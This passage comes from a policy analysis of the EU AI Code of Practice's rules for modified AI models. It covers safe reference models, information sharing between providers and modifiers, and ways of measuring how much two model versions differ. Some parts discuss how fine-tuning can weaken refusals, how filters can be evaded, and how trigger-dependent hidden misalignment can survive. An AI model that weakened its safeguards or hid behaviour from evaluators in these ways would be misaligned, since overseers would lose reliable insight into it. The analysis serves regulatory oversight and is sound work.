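Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so a modifier receives them, though its own training may weaken them. Many other safeguards run on the original provider's servers, so a company that runs a copy of the weights on its own servers doesn't get them. Examples in the Code include monitoring, filters on requests and answers, and access limited to vetted users. METR describes a system that verifies users' identities before giving them advanced cyber capabilities and sends cyber requests from everyone else to a weaker model.

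The loss can be large because safeguards work in layers. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of the harmful answers it does give, so that 0.2% of requests succeed. If fine-tuning reduces the refusal rate to 80% and the modifier has no filter, 20% succeed, a hundred times as many. A test of refusals alone would show only a tenfold increase.

This should be less of a problem when the original provider published the weights itself. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way a provider releases its model, so a sound assessment of an open model would not have relied on filters that anyone who downloads it can leave out. The problem is greater when a provider has only run a model on its own servers and then licenses the weights to a business partner. The partner needs to know which of the original conclusions depended on those servers. The original Model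 Report should help, because it must compare the risks with safeguards in place against those of the fully elicited model.

A modifier can build new filters, but it has to test them on the modified model. A filter that catches explicit instructions for an attack may miss the same content if the model has learned to write it as working code. The modifier also needs its own monitoring and incident reporting, since the original provider cannot see how the modified model's customers use it.

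A modified model may need protection against theft even if the original did not. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model with openly available weights, and it ends once a provider publishes the model's weights, so an open model needs no protection. But suppose the security company had trained the open model it downloaded heavily enough to become a provider, made it better at finding flaws than any open model, and kept the new weights private. It would probably have to protect those weights from theft with measures such as encryption and restricted access.

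### Safe reference models

A provider can also keep some of the benefit of an earlier assessment by showing that its new model is no riskier than one already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code calls the earlier model a safe reference model. It applies the concept to one systemic risk at a time, so the same model might be a safe reference for biological risk but not for cyber-attacks. To qualify, a model must meet three conditions:

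1. Its provider placed it on the market before the publication of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, or it has completed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company that wants to use it as a reference has sufficient visibility into its characteristics, such as its design, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
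3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The second condition matters most for modifiers. The Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into models it developed itself, but assumes this for another company's model only if the modifier has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. Someone who downloads an open model has the weights but may know little about its training data or safety tests. They can still try to show that they know enough, but their safety margin must be wide enough to allow for what they don't know.

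The reference model apparently must also be a systemic-risk model, because that is what the Code means by "model" unless the word "AI" comes before it. If so, Cursor probably could not use Kimi K2.5 as a safe reference for Composer 2, since Kimi K2.5 seems to fall below the systemic-risk threshold. This is odd, because a weaker original could be a very cautious standard to compare against. But if the original never needed a systemic risk assessment, there are no earlier findings to rely on.

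### Similarly safe or safer models

Once a provider has a safe reference model, it can try to show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to the same risk. The Code has three tests, and the new model must pass all of them:

1. After going through risk identification, the provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for this risk.
2. The new model's scores on relevant, state-of-the-art, light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
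3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

Under the first test, a provider can't skip the search for risks by claiming similarity. For the security assistant, the worm scenario alone would rule out the status for cyber offence. The company might still obtain the status for biological risk if it knew enough about the original model and the training on exploit code had not affected the model's relevant knowledge or refusals.

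For the second test, a provider must run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which requires rigorous testing and full elicitation. A lighter-touch evaluation has a similar name but would not be enough.

The third test covers only known differences, which could reward a provider for not looking for others. But the provider knows that it has trained the model further, and it can foresee from published research that this could weaken refusals or change behaviour. A provider that hasn't tested for these effects would therefore find it hard to defend a claim of similarity.

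The end of Appendix 2.2 adds two protections. First, providers must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error or gaps in what they know about the reference model. A small, noisy benchmark should therefore make the status harder to obtain. Second, if the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious problem with it, the provider has six months to find another suitable reference. Otherwise, it must treat the new model as subject to all of the Code's requirements, including any parts of the full assessment that it had skipped or reduced.

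A model can stay on reduced duties for six months after its reference model fails, which is a long time, but the provider must still keep risks acceptable throughout. If the problem with the reference model suggests that the new model is also dangerous, the provider must act without waiting for the six months to end.

### What the status saves

The main saving is in outside scrutiny. A provider whose model is similarly safe or safer:

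- does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for the risk in question as part of the full assessment;
- does not need to give outside evaluators free access to it after release, including to its reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- is exempt from the six-monthly update of the Model Report, if the status covers every systemic risk it has identified;
- does not need to publish a summary of the model's Model Report, or of its own framework if all its models have the status.

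The Code does not exempt such a model from risk identification, internal testing, incident reporting or safeguards. The provider still has to send the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions.

METR interprets the status more generously in the August 2025 version of its example framework. The framework's fictional developer may also use lighter evaluations and simplify its reporting for the risks concerned, although it still monitors the model and fully assesses every other risk. The Code refers to "reduced parts" of the full assessment, and its principle of proportionality supports some reduction. But none of its explicit exemptions covers a provider's internal evaluations, so the AI Office might disagree with a provider that followed this example. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code.

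### Ten small updates

A provider might use the status for one update after another, each slightly more capable than the last. Suppose its benchmark has 200 questions and the reference model scores 50%. The standard error of that score, a measure of how much it would vary by chance with a different set of similar questions, is about 3.5 points. A rise of 3 points could easily be noise, so the provider might call it negligible. Ten such updates would raise the score to 80%, but if the provider compared each one only with its predecessor, no single comparison would show a clear increase.

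If a provider compares each update with the previous one and accepts a rise of up to *m* each time, the total rise can reach *n* × *m* after *n* updates. Comparing every update with the same fixed reference keeps the total within *m*, however many updates the provider releases, so small updates cannot use up a safety margin unnoticed.

The Code does not state whether a similarly safe model can become the reference for the next one, but the better argument is probably that it can't. A reference released after the Code must have completed the full assessment, and the rule on losing a reference implies that a similarly safe model has skipped or reduced parts of it. If those parts are still outstanding, the model has not completed the full assessment. A provider could argue that the model still qualifies because it has been through the assessment process and the AI Office has its Model Report.

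Even if the Code allows chains, a provider that knows about the earlier increases would struggle to pass the third test, because nine successive gains are reasonable grounds to suspect that the risk has grown. The provider must also read the Code in light of its purpose, and a series of comparisons that conceals a 30-point improvement defeats that purpose.

The exemptions make gradual drift harder to detect. A full assessment every six months would normally reveal drift in a provider's most capable models, but if a model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the provider doesn't have to do one or have an outside evaluator test the model. The main protection is then the provider's own comparisons and the AI Office's reading of the Model Reports, so the AI Office could usefully require each report to show the scores of the last fully assessed version alongside the new ones.

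### Behaviour that light benchmarks miss

The second test is mainly about capabilities. METR restates it as a comparison on capability benchmarks, and the Code's allowance for minor increases also refers only to capabilities. The test works reasonably well if the danger is that a model has learned more chemistry, but badly if the model has become more willing to explain the chemistry it already knew.

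A modified model can score lower than its reference and still be riskier. On a refusal benchmark where a higher score means more refusals, a model that has lost most of its safety training would score lower than its reference and pass the test as worded. A provider has to reverse such scores first, so that higher always means riskier. With a quantised model, rounding may slightly reduce scores on capability tests while weakening refusals, so those scores would make the model look safer than the original when it is not.

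Short behavioural tests would help, but the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that a few standard questions can easily miss a change. A small benchmark in the wrong format could give the original and modified models the same score.

Changed propensities should count under the third test, since the Code names them among the differences a provider must consider. The Code also requires ordinary evaluations under Measure 3.2 to cover propensities where relevant. The legal text is therefore adequate if a provider takes the third test as seriously as the second. The risk is that a provider treats a table of benchmark scores as sufficient proof and adds only a sentence confirming that it knows of no other differences. For any model with new training, it would be safer to require broad behavioural tests before granting the status, and to reserve the simpler comparison for changes that are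 very unlikely to affect behaviour.

### Models from before July 2025

A model already on the market when the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference even if it never had a full assessment under the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* includes a statement, published with the final Code, that lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at the time. All three were therefore on the market early enough to meet the first condition.

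This weakens the mechanism, because a comparison is only as reliable as the judgement about its reference model. Finding that a model is no riskier than o3 is reassuring only if o3's own risk was acceptable, and the Code merely requires that there be no reasonable grounds to think otherwise. A lack of known incidents is some evidence of safety, especially for a model with many users. It is weaker evidence about rare events, such as a biological attack, which would be unlikely to happen within a few months even if the model had made them more likely.

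Several things limit the damage. The comparison is between single versions, so if a provider upgrades an old model in 2026, the original's release date doesn't qualify the upgraded version as a reference. Only the developer of a closed model like o3 is likely to have enough information to use it as a reference. And a company's newest flagship will usually outscore its models from mid-2025 and so fail the second test. The exemption is therefore most useful for smaller, cheaper models that match the older ones, and it should matter less as companies fully assess newer models that can serve as references instead.

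The drafters also had few alternatives. When they published the Code, no model had completed the assessment it describes, so without this exemption there would have been no reference models at first. A provider that wanted to release a smaller version of an existing model would have had to assess it like a new flagship model. But the drafters could have set an expiry date for the exemption, which would have encouraged providers to replace their unassessed reference models.

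### The argument from proportionality

The strongest defence of these lighter duties is that careful testing is scarce. The Code bases them on the principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and it accounts for the possibility that a provider may be unable to find qualified outside evaluators. If a company releases a flagship and four smaller models that are worse at every dangerous task, scrutinising all five equally would leave evaluators less time for the flagship. It might also lead providers to delay smaller models that would have been safer for many customers.

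The status also gives providers some incentive to release safer models, since they can avoid certain duties by keeping dangerous capabilities at or below an existing level. They still have to justify the status to the AI Office in the Model Report, and the Commission can fine them if they fail to meet their duties under the Act.

This defence is convincing for a smaller model that is clearly weaker than its reference and has the same safeguards, but less so for a long series of updates to one model, where the differences are small and the provider has a commercial reason to dismiss them. It also depends on the provider's own comparison being reliable, although the status removes the outside testing that could reveal a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be for providers to compare every update with the last fully assessed version, and for outside evaluators to test a sample of the models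 for which providers claim the status. That would keep most of the savings and make it riskier to claim similarity without good evidence.

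## What can a modifier learn from the original provider?

A modifier can reuse part of an earlier assessment only if it can see what the assessment found and what those findings relied on. Under EU law, most of this information goes to authorities, and much less goes to companies that build on a model. To fill the gaps, the modifier has to run its own tests, rely on what the original provider publishes, or negotiate a contract.

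### What the modifier needs and who receives it

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, says that a team testing a model should have, as appropriate for the risk, the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets, past results and access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A modifier that follows the Code has to meet this standard for its own testers, although the original provider holds much of the material.

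The table compares what a modifier would want to know about a systemic-risk model with what each audience receives if the original provider follows the Code.

| Information | Why the modifier needs it | Downstream companies receive | Authorities can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | To work out whether it has become a provider | Nothing | The figure and the method behind it |
| Training data and filtering | To predict what further training might bring out | Types, sources and a general account of cleaning | Also how the provider selected data and looked for unsuitable sources |
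| Architecture and size | To estimate compute and plan tests | A general description and a size range | The number of parameters |
| Evaluation results and methods | To compare the modified model with the original | No specific entry | All relevant results, with methods and samples |
| Behaviour without safeguards | To judge what happens if refusals weaken | No specific entry | A comparison of the risks with and without safeguards |
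| Known failures | To choose what to test again | The model's limitations, in general terms | Also the limitations of each safeguard |
| Serious incidents | To find routes to harm that tests missed | Nothing | Incident reports |
| Reasons for accepting the risks | To check whether they still hold | A public summary, if there is one | The full justification |

The middle rows of the table are the most important for a new assessment, but downstream companies receive the least information about them. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which reproduces that part of the Act, lists the minimum content of the documentation these companies receive. It covers items such as intended tasks, acceptable use, architecture, licence, input formats and the origin of the training data, but does not mention test results, compute or incidents.

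Article 53(1)(b) requires the original provider to supply this documentation, which must also give downstream companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations (European Commission, *Article 53*). It doesn't mention evaluation results, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly includes them in the documentation for authorities. A downstream company could still argue that it can't understand the model's capabilities and limitations without seeing some test results.

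### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) offers providers a standard form for documentation intended for authorities and downstream companies. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each entry for the AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies or some combination of them. Providers must give downstream companies the entries marked for them without being asked, but authorities must request theirs and show that they need them.

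The original provider reports training compute to the AI Office to two significant figures and to national authorities as an order of magnitude. Downstream companies receive neither figure, which helps explain why the European Commission set a substitute threshold.

Modifiers can't easily calculate the original model's training compute from the other entries either. The form withholds the number of training tokens from downstream companies and gives them only a range for the number of parameters, such as 100 to 500 billion. Even if a modifier knew the number of tokens, its estimate would span a fivefold range, far more than the 30% error that the Commission accepts. Annex XII lists the number of parameters, not a range, so a modifier could reasonably ask for the exact figure.

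Downstream companies also learn from the form whether the provider used private synthetic data, but only authorities see which models and methods generated it. This is a serious gap for modifiers worried about subliminal learning, because they would need to know which model wrote the original data to avoid combining it with data from a related model.

Providers have to tell downstream companies about any additional assets they have made available, which can include evaluation code. A modifier could use that code to repeat the original tests under the same conditions, instead of guessing at those conditions from a published score.

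### Is a modifier entitled to the documentation?

Article 53(1)(b) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into an AI system. It does not mention companies that modify models. Someone who fine-tunes a model and publishes the new weights, without building it into an AI system, therefore seems to have no right to the documentation.

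The security company in the earlier example has a better claim because its assistant is an AI system. CMS notes that different companies can provide a system and the model inside it, with obligations at both levels. The security company might provide both. If its training were extensive enough to create a new model, the original provider could argue that the assistant contains the security company's own model and that it owes the company nothing. If that argument succeeded, the company would lose its claim to information just as it became responsible for a systemic risk assessment.

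The documentation has to help system providers meet their obligations under the Act, and Article 53 does not limit these to obligations that concern systems. A company that has to assess systemic risks under Article 55 could therefore reasonably argue that it may ask for the information it needs to do so. This argument is weaker for a company that never planned to use the original model in a product. A cautious modifier would ask before training starts, while it can still show that it intends to build on the original.

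Under the Code, a downstream company can also ask for information that isn't in the form, and the provider has at most 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances (Oliver and Bommasani). The company must need the information to understand the model for its own product and to comply with the Act, and the provider can still protect its trade secrets. A question about how many tokens the testers allowed per task would probably qualify, but a request for a full set of questions about pathogens probably would not.

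A modifier may also receive documentation for the wrong version. Providers must keep old documentation for ten years after release, but they have to give downstream companies only the most recent edition. A company that downloaded a model a year ago should ask for the edition that describes its copy.

Many modifiers start with open models, where these duties may not apply. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and usage, unless the model is a systemic-risk model. Several developers of open models, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories, so the 14-day limit does not bind them.

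### What the public can see

The Model Report is the most detailed account of an assessment. The AI Office receives it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The report contains all the test results relevant to understanding the risks, an explanation of how testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Together with the provider's reasons for accepting the risks, this information would give a modifier an excellent starting point.

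Providers have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues don't specify whose assessment counts, so a modifier could argue that publication is necessary for its own. Even then, the provider can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A modifier might learn from the summary that the provider judged cyber risk acceptable, without learning that the judgement depended on a filter.

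Developers sometimes publish more than the form would give a downstream company. The technical report on Kimi K2.5, the model behind Cursor's Composer 2, gives the number of parameters, the number active per token and the number of training tokens. A downstream company would learn from the form only that the model has more than a trillion parameters. The published figures are enough for the rough compute estimate given earlier.

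On that estimate, Kimi K2.5 also falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so its developer would not have had to assess systemic risks or write a Model Report. If its licence meets the conditions for the open-source exemption, the developer would not have to give Cursor the Annex XII documentation either. Coding scores and model size don't show how Kimi K2.5 behaves once someone removes its refusals, so Cursor would have to test that itself.

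Composer 2 shows how the problem can grow when another company builds on a modified model. Cursor confirmed which model it had started from only under pressure from users. A provider that uses the form, however, has to name the earlier model and its version to both authorities and downstream companies, so the next modifier would at least know where else to look.

Independent research can supply some of what the original developer leaves out. For example, Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, and a modifier of one of them could use the results to decide how broadly to test for emergent misalignment. However, the modifier's own data and training method might produce a different effect.

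### A modifier with downloaded weights

A company that has a model's weights and public model card (the developer's summary of the model and its tests) can verify a great deal. It can count the parameters, run tests with any token budget, remove the model's refusals and examine its internal activity. It can also run the same tests on the original and modified models, so it does not need the developer's scores to compare them.

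A modifier has to trust the developer's account of the training data. It may also have to trust some reported scores, particularly if the developer has not released the questions or explained the test settings. If it downloaded the weights from a third party, it needs a way to confirm that nobody altered them. A secure hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, would help. The form has an entry for one, but only authorities receive that entry, so the developer would have to publish the hash separately.

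A company that modifies a model usually cannot find out whether the original training data included the test questions. A model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is. Further training could make it forget those answers while it gains real skill, so its score might stay the same even though it had become more dangerous.

A modifier who has the weights still can't rule out hidden behaviour, such as the trigger-dependent misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced. The weights also don't show which incidents other users reported privately to the developer, or what the developer would have considered an unacceptable risk.

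### A customer that fine-tunes through an API

An API customer can verify much less because it can test only the whole service. When a harmful request fails, the customer may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

Suppose fine-tuning weakens refusals as much as in the earlier example, from 98% to 80%, but the provider's filter still catches 90% of harmful answers. About 2% of harmful requests then succeed. If the customer tries 100 such requests on the tuned model, it has about a 13% chance of seeing none succeed. It could then conclude that the refusals were intact, when in fact the model was giving harmful answers and the filter was blocking most of them. If the original provider later relaxed the filter, the success rate could rise as high as 20%.

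The customer therefore has to trust the original provider to keep the filter working and to say which version of the model the customer has tuned. The customer cannot examine the weights or test the model without the provider's safeguards unless the provider arranges it, and may not see the model's full reasoning either. The provider might also mistake a safety test for an attack and suspend the customer's account.

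This customer often has the clearest legal claim to documentation, since it typically builds the tuned model into a product. However, the documentation contains little to help with these problems. The provider's own test results for the tuned version would probably be most useful to the customer.

### A modifier with a contract

A modifier with a contract can check the original results by repeating some of the tests. Suppose the original provider shares 200 test results, of which 20 are wrong. If the modifier repeats 20 of the tests, chosen at random, it has about an 89% chance of finding at least one error. It can do this only if the contract gives it the version of the model that the provider tested, the questions and the settings, as well as the scores.

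The modifier must still trust the provider to share everything relevant, because a random check of 200 results cannot reveal a failed test the provider left out. A contract can reduce this problem by requiring the provider to hand over all its results for a given risk and to say which tests it abandoned. A contract can't help with risks the provider never considered.

Orrick expects original providers to consider adding licence terms about modifications, for example to obtain performance information. Modifiers have good reason to ask for information in return. The contract should cover test results, the safeguards that the original conclusions relied on, and any incident or flaw the provider discovers later. The Code encourages modifiers to report serious incidents to the original provider, but it has no matching commitment for providers to warn modifiers.

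Full information about the original model, including its weights, would also give the modifier the visibility it needs to use that model as a safe reference model.

### Why original providers hold information back

The most obvious reason for a provider to withhold information is to protect trade secrets. Details of training data and methods could help a competitor, and some modifiers are competitors. The Act protects trade secrets in documentation for downstream companies and in material that authorities receive. Trade secrecy is a good reason to withhold a training recipe, but a weaker reason to withhold the conditions under which a safety judgement would fail.

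Some test material is dangerous in itself. A detailed set of questions and answers about growing a pathogen could help the people the test is meant to stop. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may train on the questions. The Code allows providers to use substitute tests when the real material is classified, and these substitutes might be easier to share.

Access also creates security risks. A model without refusals is useful for testing but can also be misused, and a precise description of a filter can help attackers evade it. Samwald and colleagues tell providers to consider these dangers even when giving their own testers deeper access, and a provider will naturally be more careful with an outside company.

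The developer of an open model also cannot practically negotiate with each of the thousands of people who may download it. The developer may have no commercial relationship with any of them and little to gain from answering their questions.

### How could they share more?

Recital (e) of the Code's Safety and Security chapter recognises the value of working with modifiers and of sharing test methods and infrastructure. It also mentions agreements to share information about systemic risks while protecting sensitive material, but a recital does not oblige a provider to sign one. The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could draft a standard agreement so that small modifiers would not have to negotiate one from scratch.

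The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises the Code for requiring signatories to share model documentation only with the AI Office and downstream companies, and proposes public reporting. This would help people who modify open models and have no contract with the developer. But the complete documentation form has no entry for safety test results, so publishing it would not be enough for a risk assessment.

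Shared test suites would help more. An original provider could release its harmless tests with the weights, along with the token budgets, tools and scoring rules it used. A modifier could then run the tests on both the original and modified models and compare the scores. This would work for tests of general behaviour and many refusal tests, but the most hazardous questions would have to stay private.

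For those questions, the independent evaluator that tested the original model could run the same private tests on the modified one and return only the scores. The modifier could then learn that its model has improved at a dangerous task without seeing the questions. The evaluator would need the original provider's permission to reveal the original scores, because the Code requires evaluators to protect commercially confidential information. The provider might more readily accept a simple statement that the modified model scored materially higher.

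The Code also limits how long a provider can hold back evaluators' findings. If the provider has given evaluators access to a released model and they follow its disclosure rules, it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Modifiers could use the published findings without any agreement of their own, although the evaluators may not have tested the version or the risk that matters to a particular modifier.

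The AI Office is in the best position to spot omissions because it may hold Model Reports from both companies. If the original provider's report describes a weakness that the modifier has not tested for, the Office could ask the modifier to run a suitable test without disclosing where the idea came from, since it would have to keep the original report confidential. It could ask only after the modifier had told it about the new model, and it would have no original report to compare if the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold.

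## How can the difference between two versions of a model be measured?

A provider can keep part of an old assessment, or claim that a new version is no riskier than the last, only if it can show how much the two versions differ. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure that difference. It is one of six studies that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says the experts' work informed the Guidelines but does not represent the Commission's position.

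The study is about when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new model under the AI Act. It covers one part of that question, how much the model's behaviour has changed, and two ways to estimate this. A developer can test both versions and compare the results, or predict the change from facts about the modification, such as how much compute it took. Prediction is usually faster and cheaper but only approximate.

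Either approach produces a number, but someone still has to decide how large that number must be for a modified model to count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues decline to set this threshold because they consider it a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models each possible threshold would classify as new. The measurements can still help a provider decide which parts of an assessment to redo, whether or not the model is legally new.

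### Capability profiles

An overall benchmark score mixes easy and hard questions, so it gives little idea of what a model can now do that it couldn't do before. A capability profile instead records how difficult a task the model can handle in each of several domains. A companion study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), explains how to build one with a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels":

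1. Researchers write a rubric for each domain, describing what a question at each level demands.
2. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question in a large collection. ADeLe has more than 16,000, taken from existing benchmarks. One question might need very little searching but a lot of reasoning.
3. The model under test answers the questions.
4. For each domain and level, the researchers calculate the share it got right. They leave out questions that are harder in another domain, since a model might fail a simple reasoning question because the text was hard to understand.
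5. The model's ability in a domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

The companion study suggests calibrating the levels against people, so that about one person in 100 could solve a question at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Testers would have to extrapolate the highest levels from easier questions, because they would need to test an enormous number of people to find even one who succeeds.

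The recommended profile has four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Unlike an ordinary score, a profile helps to predict how a model will do on unfamiliar tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which introduced ADeLe, found that predictions based on tasks' rated demands outperformed other automated predictors, especially on new tasks and new benchmarks. A modification that shifts the profile will therefore probably also change how the model performs in untested uses.

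### From two profiles to one distance

The table shows invented profiles for an original model and two modified versions.

| | Search | Comprehension | Abstraction | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Version A | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Version B | 3.325 | 2.825 | 3.825 | 2.325 |

The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes in all the domains, whether they are gains or losses. For version A, it is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.3. For version B, it is 4 × 0.325, which is also 1.3. The L∞ distance is the size of the largest single change, so it is 1.0 for version A and 0.325 for version B.

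On the scale calibrated against people, the original could solve reasoning questions that one person in 100 can solve, and version A can solve ones that one in 1,000 can solve. Version B has improved in every domain, but only enough to solve questions that about half as many people can solve as before. If weak reasoning stopped the original from planning an attack, version A is much more worrying, but a threshold based on the L1 distance would treat the two versions alike.

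Pacchiardi and colleagues nevertheless prefer L1, because it tracks a series of changes better. Suppose one update raises search by 0.5 and the next raises comprehension by 0.5. The L1 distance from the original is 0.5 after the first update and 1.0 after both, while the L∞ distance stays at 0.5. That is a good reason to use L1 to decide whether a model has become a different model. For a risk assessment, a provider would do better to calculate both distances or set a separate limit for each domain.

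Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses. A version that lost 0.325 in every domain would also have an L1 distance of 1.3, although it would probably be less dangerous. A provider interested in dangerous abilities could count only the gains, but it should still look at the losses if a safeguard relied on a lost ability, such as recognising disguised requests.

A bigger problem is that all four domains are general, and none covers knowledge of pathogens or skill at finding software flaws. The security company's model could learn a great deal about exploits while its profile hardly changed, and L∞ cannot reveal a jump in an ability that no domain measures. According to the Joint Research Centre's companion study, researchers could apply the same method to a new set of questions on a specific area. A systemic risk assessment would need such a set for each risk.

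Both versions also need the same test conditions. If only the modified model has a search tool, the distance includes the effect of the tool. The companion study recommends fixing the prompts, settings and tools in advance, checking whether the test questions have leaked into the training data, and repeating some questions in different words.

### Comparing answers question by question

Two versions can have identical profiles and still answer many questions differently, because a profile records only how many questions a model gets right at each level. To capture these differences, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed for multiple-choice tests:

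CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two versions would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For each question, the tester multiplies the two versions' probabilities for each option and adds up the products. The tester then averages these sums over all the questions.

Expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach by chance if they were right as often as these two. Let *p* and *q* be the average probabilities that the two versions give to the correct option, and let *k* be the number of options, assumed to be the same for every question. Expected agreement is then:

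*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) / (*k* − 1)

Without this correction, any two accurate models would look similar just because both are usually right. For example, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of questions.

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B.

| Correct option | First model (A, B) | Second model (A, B) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
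| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is 0.61, the average of the last column. Both models give the correct option a probability of 0.55 on average, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is 0.105 / 0.495, or about 0.21.

That looks low for two models that both favour A each time, but even if the tester compares the first model with an exact copy of itself, CAPA is only about 0.49, because an unsure model would not always pick the same option twice. A rule like "a model is new if CAPA falls below 0.8" would therefore classify some unchanged models as new. A provider should first calculate the original's agreement with itself and use that as the baseline.

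If a service doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0. If two versions each answer six out of ten questions correctly, with four options per question, the agreement expected by chance is 0.36 + 0.16 / 3, or about 0.41. CAPA is then 0.83 if they choose the same option nine times out of ten, but 0.15 if they do so only five times, even though both versions score 60% in each case.

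Pacchiardi and colleagues think profiles are more suitable for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, because CAPA would need a huge range of benchmarks to represent everything the model can do. For a risk assessment, CAPA has the advantage that a provider could calculate it on a narrow set of questions, such as those about pathogens. A sharp fall would be a reason to examine the answers closely, but it would not show whether they had become more dangerous.

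### Predicting the change from how it was made

Testing two versions thoroughly takes time, so predicting the change from the modification itself would be convenient. The study considers several possible predictors, including cost, compute, the amount and variety of the data, and the strength of the alteration, such as the number of weights that changed. All of these apply to fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning, but only strength applies to quantisation, for instance the number of bits that remain for each weight. Compute, the Commission's legal criterion, therefore does not indicate how much quantisation has changed a model.

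How much a given amount of compute changes a model also depends on the fine-tuning method. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, needs less compute than full fine-tuning. Removing skills is also much easier than adding them, so a prediction of the change has to account for what the modifier was trying to do.

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on a proxy without testing it first. They propose a protocol for one type of modification at a time:

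1. Choose the measures that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary those measures systematically.
3. Apply them to several models.
4. Compare the capability profiles before and after.
5. If the measures predict the change well enough, convert the threshold for profiles into a threshold for the proxy.

To test quantisation, a researcher might round the weights of several models to eight, six and four bits and compare the models' profiles at each level. Testing every technique this way would be impossible, but a regulator could start with the most popular ones, such as LoRA fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation.

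Later results suggest that a reliable proxy may be hard to find. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, tested models at Amazon with their weights rounded to four bits. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points for Mistral Small 3.1 and by 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.3-70B it fell by 39 points, apparently because of a bug in the software that ran the model. The proxy was the same in all three cases, and only a direct test could reveal the bug.

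The effects of fine-tuning are probably even harder to predict. Domingues and colleagues found that the same data can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all. The proposed proxies measure how much data a modifier used and how varied it was, but not whether the answers in it were good or bad. Because the protocol checks proxies against capability profiles, a proxy could pass and still miss a change in how the model tends to behave.

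### Showing that a model is no worse

If a provider tests a modified model and the original on a dangerous task and finds no statistically significant difference, that is weak evidence that the modified model is no better at the task. A small test usually shows no significant difference even when there is a real one, so a provider that relied on this method could help its case by testing less.

To show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one, medical researchers use a non-inferiority test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Applied to models, the tester first chooses a margin, the largest increase it would accept, and assumes that the modified model exceeds the original by at least that much. It rejects this assumption only if the results would be very unlikely if the assumption were true. In practice, the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase has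 to be below the margin. A small test gives a wide interval, so testing less makes it harder to show that the increase is below the margin.

Suppose both models really answer 40% of questions correctly and the margin is 3 points. The tester accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that exceeds the margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that hasn't changed. If the two sets of answers are independent, each model needs to answer about this many questions:

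(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.03² ≈ 3,300

The numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The middle part reflects how much scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, halving the margin requires four times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, uses the same kind of approximation to calculate how many questions a tester needs to detect a given gap between two models.

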